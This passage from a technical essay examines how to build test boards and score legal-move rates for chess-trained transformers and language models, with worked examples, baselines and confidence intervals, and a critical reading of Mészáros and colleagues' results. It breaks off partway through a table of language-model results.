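The only difference is that the knight is on a7 instead of h7, so Black's king could have come from h7. Both boards have the same pieces, neither king is in check, and the knight has three moves on either square. If a network did consistently worse on the first board in many pairs like this, crowding or a shortage of legal moves could not explain the difference.

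One pair proves little, since the knight's new square may affect the network's choices for reasons unrelated to whether the position is reachable. Experimenters would need hundreds of pairs built from different boards with different edits. They could also make an equally small edit that leaves the position reachable, such as moving the knight to another safe square, to see how much the network's choices change when any piece moves.

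Matching the number of legal moves takes some searching. Adding a seventh and eighth pawn to a side with three queens makes the position unreachable, but the pawns also block the queens and have moves of their own. A program can try many edits and keep only those that leave the reachable position and its unreachable twin with the same total number of pieces, the same player in check, if any, and about the same number of legal moves. Replacing one piece with another always preserves the total but usually changes the number of legal moves.

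The other FEN fields need as much care as the board. Of the 500 rotated pairs that Hu and colleagues used, 223 had castling rights only in the original. They kept a pair only if Stockfish evaluated the two boards almost equally, which is reasonable when comparing evaluations. In a test of legality, the difference could make a right answer wrong, because e1g1 might be legal on only one of the boards. It is simplest to remove all castling rights and any en passant square from both boards before editing, unless the test is about those rules.

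The move counters in a FEN line can also contradict the board. Hu and colleagues removed the pawns without updating the counters, so some correspond to only three half-moves of play. No game can lose all 16 pawns that quickly, because each half-move captures at most one piece. The arrangement of pieces may be reachable, but not with those counters. Both twins should have the same counters, with a move number high enough to account for the missing pieces.

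Every board also needs at least one legal move. A learned policy always outputs a move, so in checkmate or stalemate it would fail however well it knew the rules. The set must also exclude duplicates, which make it look larger than it is. If a program drew 1,000 boards at random from the 5,036 unreachable starting arrangements without excluding repeats, about 90 would be duplicates.

The last step is to audit the labels before giving the boards to any model. For an invalid position, the experimenter can run a validity check that lists every fault and keep the board only if the intended fault is the only one. At most 131 of the 500 boards that Hu and colleagues used would pass, since the other 369 had several faults. For an unreachable position meant to be otherwise normal, the check should find no faults except, in newer versions, too much material. The experimenter then has to use a promotion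 count or a backwards argument to show that no game can reach the position, and store it with the board so that others can verify it.

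## How is a move scored on such a board?

Given a board and a list of its legal moves, a program can score the policy's output in several ways. The same policy can get 100% by one of them and 60% by another.

### A board with a pinned bishop

The differences are easiest to see on a board with few moves:

`6k1/4r3/8/8/8/4B3/8/2B1K3 w - - 0 1`

White has a king on e1 and bishops on c1 and e3. Black has a king on g8 and a rook on e7. The position is legal, but Mészáros and colleagues would have withheld it from training because both bishops are on dark squares. The bishop on e3 is the only piece between the rook and White's king.

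| White piece | Pseudo-legal destinations | Pseudo-legal moves | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop on c1 | a3, b2, d2 | 3 | 3 |
| Bishop on e3 | a7, b6, c5, d4, d2, f2, g1, f4, g5, h6 | 10 | 0 |
| King on e1 | d1, d2, e2, f1, f2 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | | 18 | 8 |

A bishop leaves its file whenever it moves, so the pinned bishop has no legal moves. The king can step to e2 because the bishop still shields it there.

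The move generator in python-chess finds any piece that stands alone between the king and an enemy rook, bishop or queen. It lets that piece move only along the line through the king. Tracing its code by hand for this board also gives 18 and 8, and `board.legal_moves.count()` should return 8.

### Scoring the top choice and the probabilities

Suppose a policy gives this board the following probabilities:

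| Move | Probability | Legal? |
|---|---|---|
| e1f2 (king) | 40% | Yes |
| e3d4 (pinned bishop) | 30% | No |
| c1b2 (free bishop) | 20% | Yes |
| e3h6 (pinned bishop) | 10% | No |

Write L(s) for the set of legal moves on board s, and a*(s) for the policy's most probable move. Over n boards, the legal-move rate is:

legal-move rate = (1/n) Σ 1[a*(s_i) ∈ L(s_i)]

The bracket is 1 if the top choice is legal and 0 if it isn't. Here the top choice, e1f2, is legal, so the board counts as a full success.

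A study usually reports the legal probability mass as an average over its boards. For one board it is:

M(s) = Σ π(a | s), summed over all a in L(s)

This policy has a legal probability mass of 40% + 20% = 60%.

To find out which pieces cause the trouble, the program can do the same sum for each type of piece t. It divides the probability on that type's legal moves by the probability on all outputs that start from a square where the player has such a piece:

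M_t(s) = Σ π(a | s) over legal moves of t ÷ Σ π(a | s) over all moves of t

The king scores 40/40 (100%) and the bishops score 20/60 (33%), so the policy's problem on this board is with its bishops. Neither of the other scores could show this.

A policy can put most of its probability on legal moves and still rank an illegal move first. If thirty legal moves have 3% each and one illegal move has 10%, the legal probability mass is 90%, but the top choice is illegal.

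If a policy puts 99% of its probability on one legal rook move, its legal mass is at least 99% however it distributes the rest. One remedy is to exclude the top move and calculate the legal share of the remaining probability. If the legal mass in this example is 99.3%, only 0.3 of the remaining 1 percentage point is on legal moves, or 30%.

The share for each piece type has a different gap, because it leaves out any probability on moves that start from an empty square or an enemy piece. Every share could be 100% even if half the total probability were on such moves. A low share may also matter little if the policy rarely moves that piece. Mészáros and colleagues calculated these shares on boards with only the two kings and the type of piece they were examining. This isolates how the piece moves but makes pins unlikely.

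*Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents* (2020) already broke errors down by piece for moves written by GPT-2, an early language model, and found that bishops had a considerably higher error rate than other pieces. Its program tested each move against the rules for that type of piece. A program that did only this would accept all 18 pseudo-legal moves on the board above.

### Separating the kinds of illegal move

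Summing the probability of all illegal moves combines mistakes of very different severity. Moving a pinned bishop along a diagonal is a less serious mistake than moving it like a knight. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) therefore divides the probability into eight classes for positions where the player is in check. Separate classes cover moves that ignore the check, king moves to an attacked square, and moves that expose the king to another piece.

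One of its networks, with 64 million parameters, was trained without replies to checks as targets. When in check, it put 48% of its probability on moves that would have been legal without the check, and only 44% on legal moves. It could still distinguish among the legal replies. The one it gave the highest probability was the move actually played in 63.6% of positions with at least two such replies, compared with 67.6% for a network trained on everything and 30.4% for chance.

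So the network could rank the legal replies almost normally, and its main fault was failing to rule out the illegal ones. Once its training included replies to checks again, the share of probability on moves that ignored the check fell from 48% to 14% within eight training steps, and the share on legal moves rose to 73%.

### Taking the top move or sampling

Mészáros and colleagues always used their network's most probable move. A program can instead sample a move from the network's probabilities, in which case the expected share of legal moves equals the average total probability the network gives to legal moves.

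Many programs also have a temperature setting, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them to add up to 1. A low temperature favors the top choice, and a high one flattens the differences. For the policy above, the chance of a legal move is:

| How the program picks the move | Chance of a legal move |
|---|---|
| Top choice | 100% |
| Sampling with T = 0.5 | 67% |
| Sampling with T = 1 | 60% |
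| Sampling with T = 2 | 56% |

A study that samples therefore has to state the temperature.

The gap between the two methods can be small. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) reports both scores for Allie, a network that imitates human players. On positions from Lichess games, Allie's top choice was legal 100.0% of the time, and illegal moves had 0.2% of the probability, so sampling would produce about one illegal move in 500. Allie did worse on unusual but legal positions from randomly generated games in which the player to move was in check. Its top choice was legal 96.6% of the time, and illegal moves had 4.1% of the probability.

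On those last positions the two error rates, 3.4% and 4.1%, are close. If Allie had put about 4% of its probability on illegal moves on every board, its top choice would almost never have been illegal. It must instead have put almost no probability on illegal moves on most boards and a large share on a few.

Some networks choose a starting square and then a destination, so a move's probability is the product of the two probabilities. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) trained some of these networks to give equal probability to every square from which a legal move can start, and then to every legal destination. On the board with the pinned bishop, a network that learned this perfectly would give half its probability to c1 and half to e1. Each move of the free bishop would get 1/6 and each king move 1/10. The network's legal probability mass would be 100%,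 but it wouldn't prefer any of the three bishop moves to the others. Behaviour cloning pushes a policy towards a single move, so comparing the two kinds of network requires care.

### What a score has to beat

A legal-move rate means little without a baseline, which is the score of a simple policy that lacks the ability in question. On the worked board, the network's list of 1,968 outputs includes 83 that start from a square with a white piece. This gives a series of baselines:

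| Policy | Chance of a legal move |
|---|---|
| Picks any of the 1,968 outputs at random | 8/1,968 = 0.4% |
| Picks at random among the 83 that start from a white piece | 8/83 = 9.6% |
| Picks at random among the 18 pseudo-legal moves, ignoring pins | 8/18 = 44% |
| Always plays e2e4 | 0% |
| Always plays e1f1 | 100% |
| Knows the rules | 100% |

A network that scored 40% on many boards like this would be about a hundred times better than random output, but no better than a policy that didn't account for pins.

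The program averages each baseline over a set of boards. For the fixed-move baseline, it calculates the share of boards on which each of the 1,968 outputs is legal and keeps the highest share. This share should be modest on boards from all stages of many games, but it is 100% on the shuffled starting positions because d2d4 is legal on all of them. The network of Mészáros and colleagues scored about 96 to 97% on these sets, which is worse than a policy that always plays d2d4.

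On Knights&Rooks, the boards with up to fifteen knights, the pin-ignoring baseline is close to 100%, because White has no pinned pieces there.

Baselines vary between sets partly because the number of legal moves varies. A histogram of legal-move counts in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) has a second peak at the low end, from positions where the player to move is in check. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), the player to move was in check on 54.0% of boards with randomly placed pieces, compared with 0.4% of the boards most like familiar games. A policy that ignored checks would do far worse on the random boards, even if it handled everything else about them equally well.

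It helps to express a score as the share of the possible improvement over a baseline. If r is the legal-move rate and b is the baseline, this is:

(r − b) / (1 − b)

A network that scores 90% on boards where the pin-ignoring baseline scores 44% has closed (90 − 44) / (100 − 44), or 82%, of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. If the baseline scores 100%, there is no gap to close and the formula divides by zero.

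The 44% is only a rough guide, however, because a network trained on strong moves doesn't pick at random. It may ignore pins and still seldom move a pinned piece. A better test uses a position where moving the pinned piece would be strong if it were legal. If Black also had a queen on a7, for example, the bishop could capture it but for the pin. White would still have 18 pseudo-legal moves, 8 of them legal, but a strong player who forgot about the pin would nearly always take the queen, so the baseline for a network that ignores pins is close to 0% legal moves.

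Some prompts in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* listed the legal moves and asked a language model to choose one. A program that copied the first move on the list would score 100%, so a legality score on those prompts measures copying. Unlike a policy with a fixed list of outputs, a language model can also give answers that aren't moves at all, and these need a separate count.

### When the rules run out

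All these scores require L(s) to exist. On an invalid position, the Laws may not determine which moves are legal, so the software has to. The python-chess documentation warns that the library plays "a kind of 'pseudo-chess'" on invalid positions.

If the side to move has no king, version 1.11.2 treats every pseudo-legal move as legal. With two kings, its generator protects only the king on the highest-numbered square, counting from a1 along each rank to h8. Small changes to the worked board show the effect:

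| White's kings | Pseudo-legal moves | Moves that python-chess lists as legal | Legal moves if every king must be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 18 | 8 | 8 |
| None | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| e1 and h1 | 21 | 21 | 11 |
| a1 and e1 | 21 | 11 | 11 |

Adding an extra king on h1 frees the pinned bishop, because the move generator no longer protects the king on e1. If the extra king is on a1 instead, the bishop stays pinned, though no rule of chess explains the difference.

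python-chess is inconsistent when a player has two kings. Its function for testing whether a move leaves the king in check looks for a single king, so with two it never reports that a move leaves either in check. A study that lists all the legal moves could therefore mark a move differently from one that tests only the chosen move with this function. With two kings, python-chess also never reports that the player is in check, so a count of boards in check would omit these.

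A different problem arises when the side not to move is in check. If Black's king stood on a3 in the worked board with White to move, the bishop on c1 would attack it. The generator would list c1a3 among eight legal moves, since it treats the king like any other piece that White can capture. The FIDE Laws forbid capturing a king, which leaves seven. Scoring against the generator's list would therefore count a king capture as correct even though the Laws forbid it.

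The Laws are unclear about how a white pawn on the first rank may move. The same code lets it advance one or two squares, so a pawn on g1 can go to g2 or g3.

A study that scores moves on such boards should name the library, version and function it used, and describe its scoring convention in words. It is usually better to leave invalid positions out of the legal-move rate.

### How much 1,000 boards can show

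A test set is a sample of the boards an experimenter could have built, so a policy's legal-move rate on it is an estimate. Miller (2024) argues in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that most work on testing language models ignores this, and the criticism applies equally to chess.

The textbook error margin for a percentage fails near 100%. If all 1,000 moves are legal, it gives a margin of zero, as though another thousand boards could never produce an error. The Wilson interval avoids this. With n boards, a legal-move rate of p and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

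[p + z²/(2n) ± z √((p(1 − p) + z²/(4n)) / n)] / (1 + z²/n)

*CogniLoad* (2025), a test of reasoning in language models, uses the same formula with z = 1.645 for 90% intervals. For 1,000 boards at 95% it gives:

| Legal moves | Legal-move rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.6% to 100% |
| 990 | 99% | 98.2% to 99.5% |
| 970 | 97% | 95.7% to 97.9% |
| 900 | 90% | 88.0% to 91.7% |

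A quick estimate is available when there are no errors at all. If the true error rate is e, the chance of n legal moves in a row is (1 − e)^n. This falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. With 1,000 boards and no errors, the true error rate is thus probably below 0.3%. (The Wilson interval allows 0.4%, because it reserves half of its 5% for the other end.)

These figures assume that the boards are independent. Suppose the 1,000 boards come from 100 games, ten from each, and that errors within a game have a correlation of 0.5. The set then gives only about as much information as 180 independent boards, and the interval is about 2.3 times as wide.

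Published margins should also be checked. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* gives Allie's two scores in random games under check as 96.6 ± 0.0 and 4.1 ± 0.2. The first score averages yes-or-no results, and the second averages probabilities. If both come from the same boards, the first margin can't be that small, because yes-or-no results averaging 96.6% vary about as much as probabilities averaging 4.1% possibly could.

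Comparing two sets of boards takes more data than estimating one rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs roughly this many boards in each set:

| True rates | Boards needed in each set |
|---|---|
| 98% and 99% | 2,300 |
| 97% and 98% | 3,800 |
| 90% and 91% | 13,500 |

If two sets have 1,000 boards each and one has a true rate of 97%, a difference can be reliably detected only when the other's true rate is at least 98.8% or at most about 94.5%. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, warns that even a 2-point gap on a few thousand items is often noise. The noise is smaller near 100%, but a 1-point gap on 1,000 boards is still weak evidence of a real difference.

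Pairing results greatly reduces the number of boards needed to detect a difference. Suppose two networks play on the same boards, and on 1.5% of them only the better network makes a legal move, while on 0.5% only the worse one does. About 1,600 boards would be enough to detect the 1-point difference, because the boards on which both succeed or both fail cancel out. The same applies to one network playing on pairs of boards that differ by a single edit.

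Testing many sets of boards also raises the risk of false positives. Eight sets make 28 possible comparisons, and at the 5% level one or two would look significant by chance even if the network were equally good on all eight. *evalci* corrected for this in a public ranking of language models, and a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant.

Small error rates also matter more in a whole game than on a single board. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one illegal move in 40 is 1 − (1 − e)^40:

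| Error rate per move | Chance of an illegal move in 40 moves |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% |
| 0.3% | 11% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 3% | 70% |

So a network with no errors on 1,000 boards could still make an illegal move in one game out of nine. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, networks trained on different collections of games chose legal moves between 94.65% and 99.98% of the time on 10,000 new games. Over 40 moves, the formula gives the worst network an 89% chance of making at least one illegal move and the best network a chance of less than 1%.

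Real errors tend to cluster, for instance in games with many checks, so more games are error-free than the formula predicts by assuming that errors are independent. But the formula can also predict too many error-free games if play reaches unfamiliar positions, such as a board with three queens, where the error rate may be much higher than the average from ordinary positions.

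## How often did a chess-trained transformer move legally on these boards?

Mészáros and colleagues' network chose a legal move on every familiar test board, on at least 96% of the boards in five unfamiliar sets, and on 90% of the boards crowded with knights and rooks. These percentages are hard to compare because on some sets a policy can find a legal move without knowing how most of the pieces move.

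### The network

The model is a transformer with 16 layers and about 270 million parameters, based on a design from Ruoss and colleagues. It was trained for 10 million steps, which covered the filtered training set nearly five times.

Mészáros and colleagues let the network choose from all 1,968 move codes, legal or not. Ruoss and colleagues had let their own policies choose only among legal moves, so 100% of those policies' moves were legal.

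The network is a modest player, solving 58.8% of the ordinary puzzles from start to finish. The best network of Ruoss and colleagues solved 95.4% of a different set of 10,000. Their network learned to estimate the value of each move instead of copying the best one, and it trained with 16 times as many examples per step. All the results below come from a single network, and a stronger one might score differently on unfamiliar boards.

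### Legal-move rates on single boards

The percentages in this table are the published ones. The counts and intervals follow from them by arithmetic.

| Test set | Kind of board | Illegal moves | Legal-move rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | Familiar | 0 of 1,000 | 100% | 99.6% to 100% |
| Ordinary test boards | Familiar | 0 of 1,000 | 100% | 99.6% to 100% |
| OOD Puzzles | Withheld | 4 of 1,000 | 99.6% | 99.0% to 99.8% |
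| More pieces | Withheld | 28 of 1,000 | 97.2% | 96.0% to 98.1% |
| Same color | Withheld | 24 of 1,000 | 97.6% | 96.5% to 98.4% |
| Chess960 starts | Nearly all unreachable | 34 of 959 | 96.45% | None |
| All starting positions | Unreachable | 30 of 1,000 | 97.0% | 95.7% to 97.9% |
| Knights&Rooks | Some reachable, some not | 98 of 1,000 | 90.2% | 88.2% to 91.9% |

The Chess960 row has no interval because the network played on all 959 non-standard starts, so there is no larger group to estimate.

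Knights&Rooks is clearly the hardest set. The More pieces, Same color and two shuffled-start sets are too close to rank. The gap between OOD Puzzles and More pieces is too large to be due to chance if the boards are independent, even though both consist of withheld boards with surplus pieces.

The comparison between the two sets of puzzles is weaker. The network made four illegal moves on puzzles with surplus pieces and none on ordinary ones, but if surplus pieces made no difference, all four errors would still occur in the same set by chance one time in eight.

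### Pinned pieces in the puzzles

The network made four illegal moves on the puzzles, each with a pinned piece. In one, a black queen on d5 was shielding its king from a white queen on b3. The network moved the black queen to g2, which would have been checkmate if the queen had not been pinned.

Mészáros and colleagues found a pinned piece on 342 of the 1,000 OOD Puzzles. The network failed on four of these boards (1.2%) and on none of the other 658. If pins had no effect, the chance of all four errors falling on boards with a pin would be about 1.4%. Pins therefore probably cause errors, although four errors is a small sample.

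The 1.2% may overstate how well the network handles pins. A pin can cause an illegal move only if the pinned piece belongs to the player whose turn it is, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 342 boards this is true of. Even on those boards, moving the pinned piece would seldom be a strong move if it were legal. The error rate could be much higher on boards like the one with the queen's move to g2, where the illegal move would have won the game.

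These errors also don't obviously depend on the surplus pieces. A player can face a tempting move with a pinned queen on an ordinary board, and the 2,000 familiar boards may not have included one like this that the network got wrong.

### Surplus pieces and a shortage of moves

The network made seven times as many illegal moves on More pieces as on OOD Puzzles. One possible reason is that More pieces has a larger share of positions where the player to move has very few legal moves.

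Fewer than three legal moves were available on probably 226 More pieces boards and 181 Same color boards, far more than the 35 ordinary test boards. The paper's appendix gives the 226 and 181 the other way round, but it seems to have swapped the rows for the two sets. For example, the network's move was among Stockfish's best five on 37.12% of the More pieces boards with at least five legal moves. The appendix lists 653 such boards, but no whole number out of 653 comes to 37.12%, while 232 out of the 625 listed for Same color is exactly 37.12%. Of the five other percentages of this type for the two sets, four also fit only if the rows are swapped back, and one fits either way.

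This shortage of moves could be enough to explain the errors, because most plausible-looking moves are illegal when a player has only one or two legal ones. The familiar boards offer a way to check this explanation.

If all 28 errors on More pieces fell on the 226 boards with one or two legal moves, the error rate on those boards would be 12%. If only the number of legal moves mattered, the network should then have made five or six errors on the 45 such boards in the two familiar sets combined. It made none, which would happen by chance about one time in 400. The mismatch would be larger if the 28 errors were spread over boards with more legal moves, because the familiar sets have many more boards of that kind.

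So a shortage of moves is probably not enough to cause the errors, and surplus pieces alone cause few, since the network made only four illegal moves on OOD Puzzles. Most of the errors may come from boards with both, such as a bare king facing two or three queens, where most of the squares next to the king are attacked by a combination of pieces that the network never trained on. Other researchers could test this by splitting the More pieces results by which side has the surplus, since Mészáros and colleagues have released the network and the test sets.

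### Pawn moves on the shuffled starts

On both sets of shuffled starts, the network moved legally less often than a policy that always plays d2d4. Its opening moves show where the errors came from.

For the Chess960 starts, the appendix counts how often the network played each pawn move and how often it moved a knight. These counts add up to 925, the number of boards on which the network's move was legal, while Stockfish's add up to all 959. The network's list evidently leaves out its 34 illegal moves.

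| Chess960 starts | Boards | Illegal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Network advanced a pawn one or two squares | 851 | 0 |
| Network chose anything else | 108 | 34 |

The pawn advances were bound to be legal. On the other 108 boards, where an illegal move was possible, the network made one 31% of the time.

The network's choice of move depended partly on which piece stood where. A knight starts on g1 in a quarter of Chess960 positions, so a policy that always played g1f3 would move legally about 25% of the time. On the boards where the network didn't advance a pawn, its move was legal 69% of the time, well above 25% but far below the 96.45% in the results table.

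The overall rate is high mainly because the network played d2d4 or c2c4 on 695 of the 959 boards. Stockfish, which examines each position afresh, chose one of those two moves on only 267. Both moves are common openings in standard chess, so the network would have seen them constantly in training. Habit could explain its preference for them on shuffled boards as easily as knowledge of the rules could.

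### Crowded boards

No single move is legal on most of the Knights&Rooks boards, so a model can't do well there by repeating one move. But White faces no checks or pins on these boards, so a move is illegal only if it starts from a square with no white piece, doesn't fit how the piece moves, passes through another piece, lands on a white piece, or puts the white king next to the black one.

The paper doesn't break down the 98 illegal moves by kind, but a rough calculation gives a sense of how good 90.2% is. If every permitted number of knights and rooks was equally common, the average board would have nine white knights, three rooks and a king. A policy that always chose one of its knights and moved it in the correct L-shape, but ignored the positions of its other pieces, would land on one of them about 19% of the time and so score about 81%. The network's 90.2% is roughly halfway between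 that score and a perfect one.

This baseline is for random knight jumps, and the network doesn't choose at random. If the network's errors came from misjudging whether a square was free, the baseline still suggests that it was far from reliable at this on these boards. On the fullest boards, with 20 white pieces, about 31% of random jumps would be illegal. Breaking down the network's errors by number of pieces would show whether they rise in the same way as the number of pieces increases.

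### Whole games

Mészáros and colleagues also entered the network in tournaments, with 100 games against each of five weakened engines. They measured the share of its moves that were legal:

| Game | Legal moves | Chance of an illegal move in 40 moves (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.92% | 3% |
| Chess960 | 99.36% | 23% |
| Horde, playing Black | 97.18% | 68% |
| Horde, playing White | 94.74% | 88% |

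The last column assumes that errors are independent. Over both colours, the legal-move rate in Horde was 95.96%.

In standard chess the network made illegal moves 0.08% of the time, although it had made none on 2,000 familiar test boards. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that promotion may explain this, because 0.29% of the boards on which the network had to move had surplus pieces. The numbers don't support them. If the network made illegal moves on those boards as often as on More pieces, 2.8% of the time, they would contribute:

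0.29% × 2.8% = 0.008%

That is about a tenth of the illegal moves. Promoted boards could account for all of them only if the network's error rate on those boards were 28%, ten times its rate on More pieces. Even at the Knights&Rooks error rate, promoted boards would account for only about a third of the illegal moves.

Most of the illegal moves in standard games therefore probably happened on boards with the usual pieces, at a rate of roughly one in 1,400. That rate is consistent with the perfect scores on familiar boards, because a network with that error rate would get through 2,000 boards without a mistake about one time in four. But it means that the 100% in the results table is an estimate, and that the network had not fully learned to move legally even on familiar kinds of board.

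The Chess960 tournament was a limited test of strange positions because full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides before the network took over. By then many of the pieces had left the first rank, and the board would often have resembled an ordinary middlegame. This may be why the network made illegal moves only 0.64% of the time in these games, compared with 3.55% on the starting positions.

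White has no king in Horde, so it can't make an illegal move by exposing one. But the network made more illegal moves as White than as Black. As White, it must have moved pawns or promoted pieces in ways they can't move, or tried to move pieces that weren't there. Black has a normal army, which probably made its moves easier to get right.

### Legal moves and good moves

Mészáros and colleagues separate following the rules from what they call strategy adaptation, which is finding good moves in unfamiliar situations. They compared the network's choices with those of Stockfish 17, searching to a depth of 20:

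| Test set | Legal | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's best ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary test boards | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| OOD Puzzles | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| More pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Same color | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starts | 96.45% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| All starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
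| Knights&Rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The last column covers only boards with at least ten legal moves.

The puzzles are the fairest test, because each has one clearly best move. Stockfish's first choice matched the published solution on 99.2% of the OOD Puzzles. Despite the surplus pieces, the network did almost as well on these as on ordinary puzzles, and the 2.8-point difference in first-choice accuracy could be noise. It solved 54.7% of the OOD Puzzles completely, compared with 58.8% of the ordinary ones.

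Agreement with Stockfish is a poorer measure of quality on positions without a single best move. Mészáros and colleagues found that Stockfish agreed with an older version's labels on only 63 of 100 ordinary test boards. The network's 56.3% is therefore not far below what a very strong player would score.

The fall to about 30% on More pieces is larger than it looks, because many of the boards have so few legal moves that a policy picking one at random would match Stockfish's first choice at least 16% of the time. But Stockfish's ranking of moves means little when one player has three queens against a bare king, since that player can often win in many ways and the other may lose whatever they do.

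On the shuffled Chess960 starts, the network's move was usually among Stockfish's top ten, but there are at most 20 legal moves if castling is ignored, so agreement with Stockfish's first choice is more informative. The network matched that choice on 22.7% of the starts, while always playing d2d4 would have matched it on 15.6%, so the network adapted its openings slightly to the new arrangement.

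On Knights&Rooks, the network agreed with Stockfish about as often as random legal moves would. By a rough estimate, the average board has 65 legal moves, so a random one would be Stockfish's first choice about 1.5% of the time and among its top ten about 15% of the time. The network's figures were 2.0% and 13.8%. Mészáros and colleagues call this the only failure of strategy adaptation among their sets. The failure may be less complete than these figures suggest, since with a dozen extra pieces White probably has many moves that win equally quickly. Counting how often the network's move kept or shortened a forced checkmate would show how complete the failure was.

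The tournaments measure playing strength more directly. In standard chess the network scored 61% and finished third of six, close behind Stockfish at level 3 of 20. In Chess960 it scored 36% and finished fifth, ahead of only Stockfish at level 0. In Horde it scored 15% and finished last, playing against Fairy-Stockfish, a version of Stockfish that supports chess variants.

The paper states that the network won 31 of its 250 Horde games as White and 76 of 250 as Black. However, its results table implies 45 wins as Black if no games were drawn, since the network lost 205 of those games. Adding the 31 wins as White gives 76 wins in total, which matches the 15% score.

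This weakens the paper's claim that the network plays better as Black, with the unfamiliar goal of capturing every white piece, than as White, with 36 pawns. The gap between 18% and 12.4% could be due to chance. Black was also the easier side to play, winning about 61% of the games between Fairy-Stockfish engines.

Mészáros and colleagues found a smaller gap between standard chess and Chess960 on Lichess, where the network's rating was higher than those of 48.5% of players in fast standard games, 42.9% in Chess960 and 8.4% in Horde. The researchers suggest that people, unlike Stockfish, rely on memorised openings and so also play Chess960 less well. But only 14% of the network's opponents in the fast standard games were people, compared with 57% in Chess960. The rest were other programs, so the two ratings are based on games against different mixes of opponents.

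### The order in which the network learned

Mészáros and colleagues tested the network repeatedly during training. At the start, it spread probability almost evenly over all the moves. In their example puzzle, with Black to move, the probability first became concentrated on moves from squares with black pieces. The network also stopped giving probability to a pawn on f7 that couldn't move. By the end, nearly all the probability was on moves by one knight.

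They tracked two scores on the ordinary puzzles and the OOD Puzzles, the legal-move rate and the legal probability mass. The scores rose in this order:

1. the legal-move rate on ordinary puzzles
2. the legal-move rate on OOD Puzzles
3. the legal probability mass on ordinary puzzles
4. the legal probability mass on OOD Puzzles

Most of the improvement came early, apparently within the first million of the 10 million steps, and all four scores were almost perfect by the end.

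For part of its training, the network made legal moves more often on ordinary puzzles than on OOD Puzzles, which used kinds of boards withheld from training. It had therefore learned something that worked for the usual pieces but didn't yet carry over to boards with three queens. Further training on the usual pieces alone closed most of the gap.

A single legal move can account for nearly all of the legal probability mass, so a rise in that mass doesn't show that the network has identified all the legal moves, although the paper describes it that way.

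Mészáros and colleagues also see signs of "an emergent compositional understanding of the game" because the network first learned to move its own pieces. An equally good and simpler explanation is that this pattern is probably the easiest to find in the data. Every training label starts from a square with one of the player's own pieces, and the FEN line uses capital and small letters to distinguish the two sides. The pattern would help a network that relied on shortcuts as much as one that was learning rules.

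### What Mészáros and colleagues concluded

Overall, they conclude that the network shows compositional generalisation, meaning it can apply what it has learned about familiar parts to new combinations of them. Their main evidence is that it continues to obey the rules on boards that break some regularity of the training data (rule extrapolation). They consider its ability to adapt its strategy limited, and they name long-term planning and Horde as weaknesses. They also caution that they couldn't control who played against it on Lichess.

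The withheld puzzles are the best evidence that the network knows the rules. It made legal moves on 996 of 1,000 boards, and most of those moves were strong, even though it had never trained on a board with surplus pieces and no fixed move would have worked. The shuffled starts are much weaker evidence, because nearly nine in ten of the network's moves there were pawn advances that could not have been illegal.

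Two 2026 versions of the study, *Out-of-Distribution Study of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* and *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, differ in emphasis from the earlier one. Their almost identical abstracts describe the network's reasoning about rules as robust and its strategic reasoning as "more limited". Both titles drop the word "compositionality", though the abstracts still end by suggesting a compositional understanding. Neither abstract gives a legal-move rate or corrects an earlier figure. The network learned from positions in human games paired with moves from Stockfish, but a summary for general readers, added in the second version, describes it as learning from "examples of human games".

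## How often do language models move legally on randomly arranged boards?

Mészáros and colleagues trained their network on chess alone. General-purpose language models, such as the GPT models behind ChatGPT, learn mainly from ordinary text, which includes chess games, opening guides and some FEN lines. When researchers gave five of these models boards with randomly placed pieces and little or no chance to reason first, none of them produced a legal move more than half the time.

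The figures come from *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, by Leonard Pleiss, Maximilian Schiffer and Robert von Weizsäcker. The paper appeared in January 2026, and its fourth version followed in November.

### Three sets of 500 boards

The first set consists of positions from well-known openings. Pleiss and colleagues started from the initial position and worked outwards through a Lichess database of 2.7 million games between strong players. They kept each position that had occurred in at least 1,000 games until they had 500 positions, so all of these come from the first few moves and have almost all their pieces.

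For the second set, a program played ten random legal moves for each side from the starting position. These random-move boards are all legal positions, but none occurs in the database.

In the third set, the pieces are placed at random. The program puts the two kings on random squares, then makes ten weighted random draws for each side, with a weight of 4 for a pawn, 2 for a knight, bishop or rook, and 1 for a queen. It skips any draw that would give a side more pieces of one type than it starts a game with. This works out to about eight pieces per side besides the king. The program discards boards that fail the python-chess validity check, are already checkmate or stalemate, or appear in the Lichess database.

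The random-placement boards are therefore not invalid, and legal moves on them are well defined. They can't be said to have been withheld from training, because nobody outside the companies knows what the models trained on. Neither side has a third knight or a second queen, but a side may have two bishops on squares of the same colour. Some of the boards are probably reachable and others not, and Pleiss and colleagues don't separate the two.

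Each model received a FEN line and a request for the best move, with no list of legal moves. It had to give the move in Universal Chess Interface (UCI) notation, repeat it in Standard Algebraic Notation (SAN), and then justify it in up to three sentences. SAN names the piece and its destination, so the knight move g1f3 becomes Nf3.

### Illegal moves by model

The table shows how often each model failed to give a legal move. Reasoning here means text that a model generates before it answers, and GPT-5 lets the user choose how much.

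| Model | Released | Reasoning | Openings | Random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2023 | None | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
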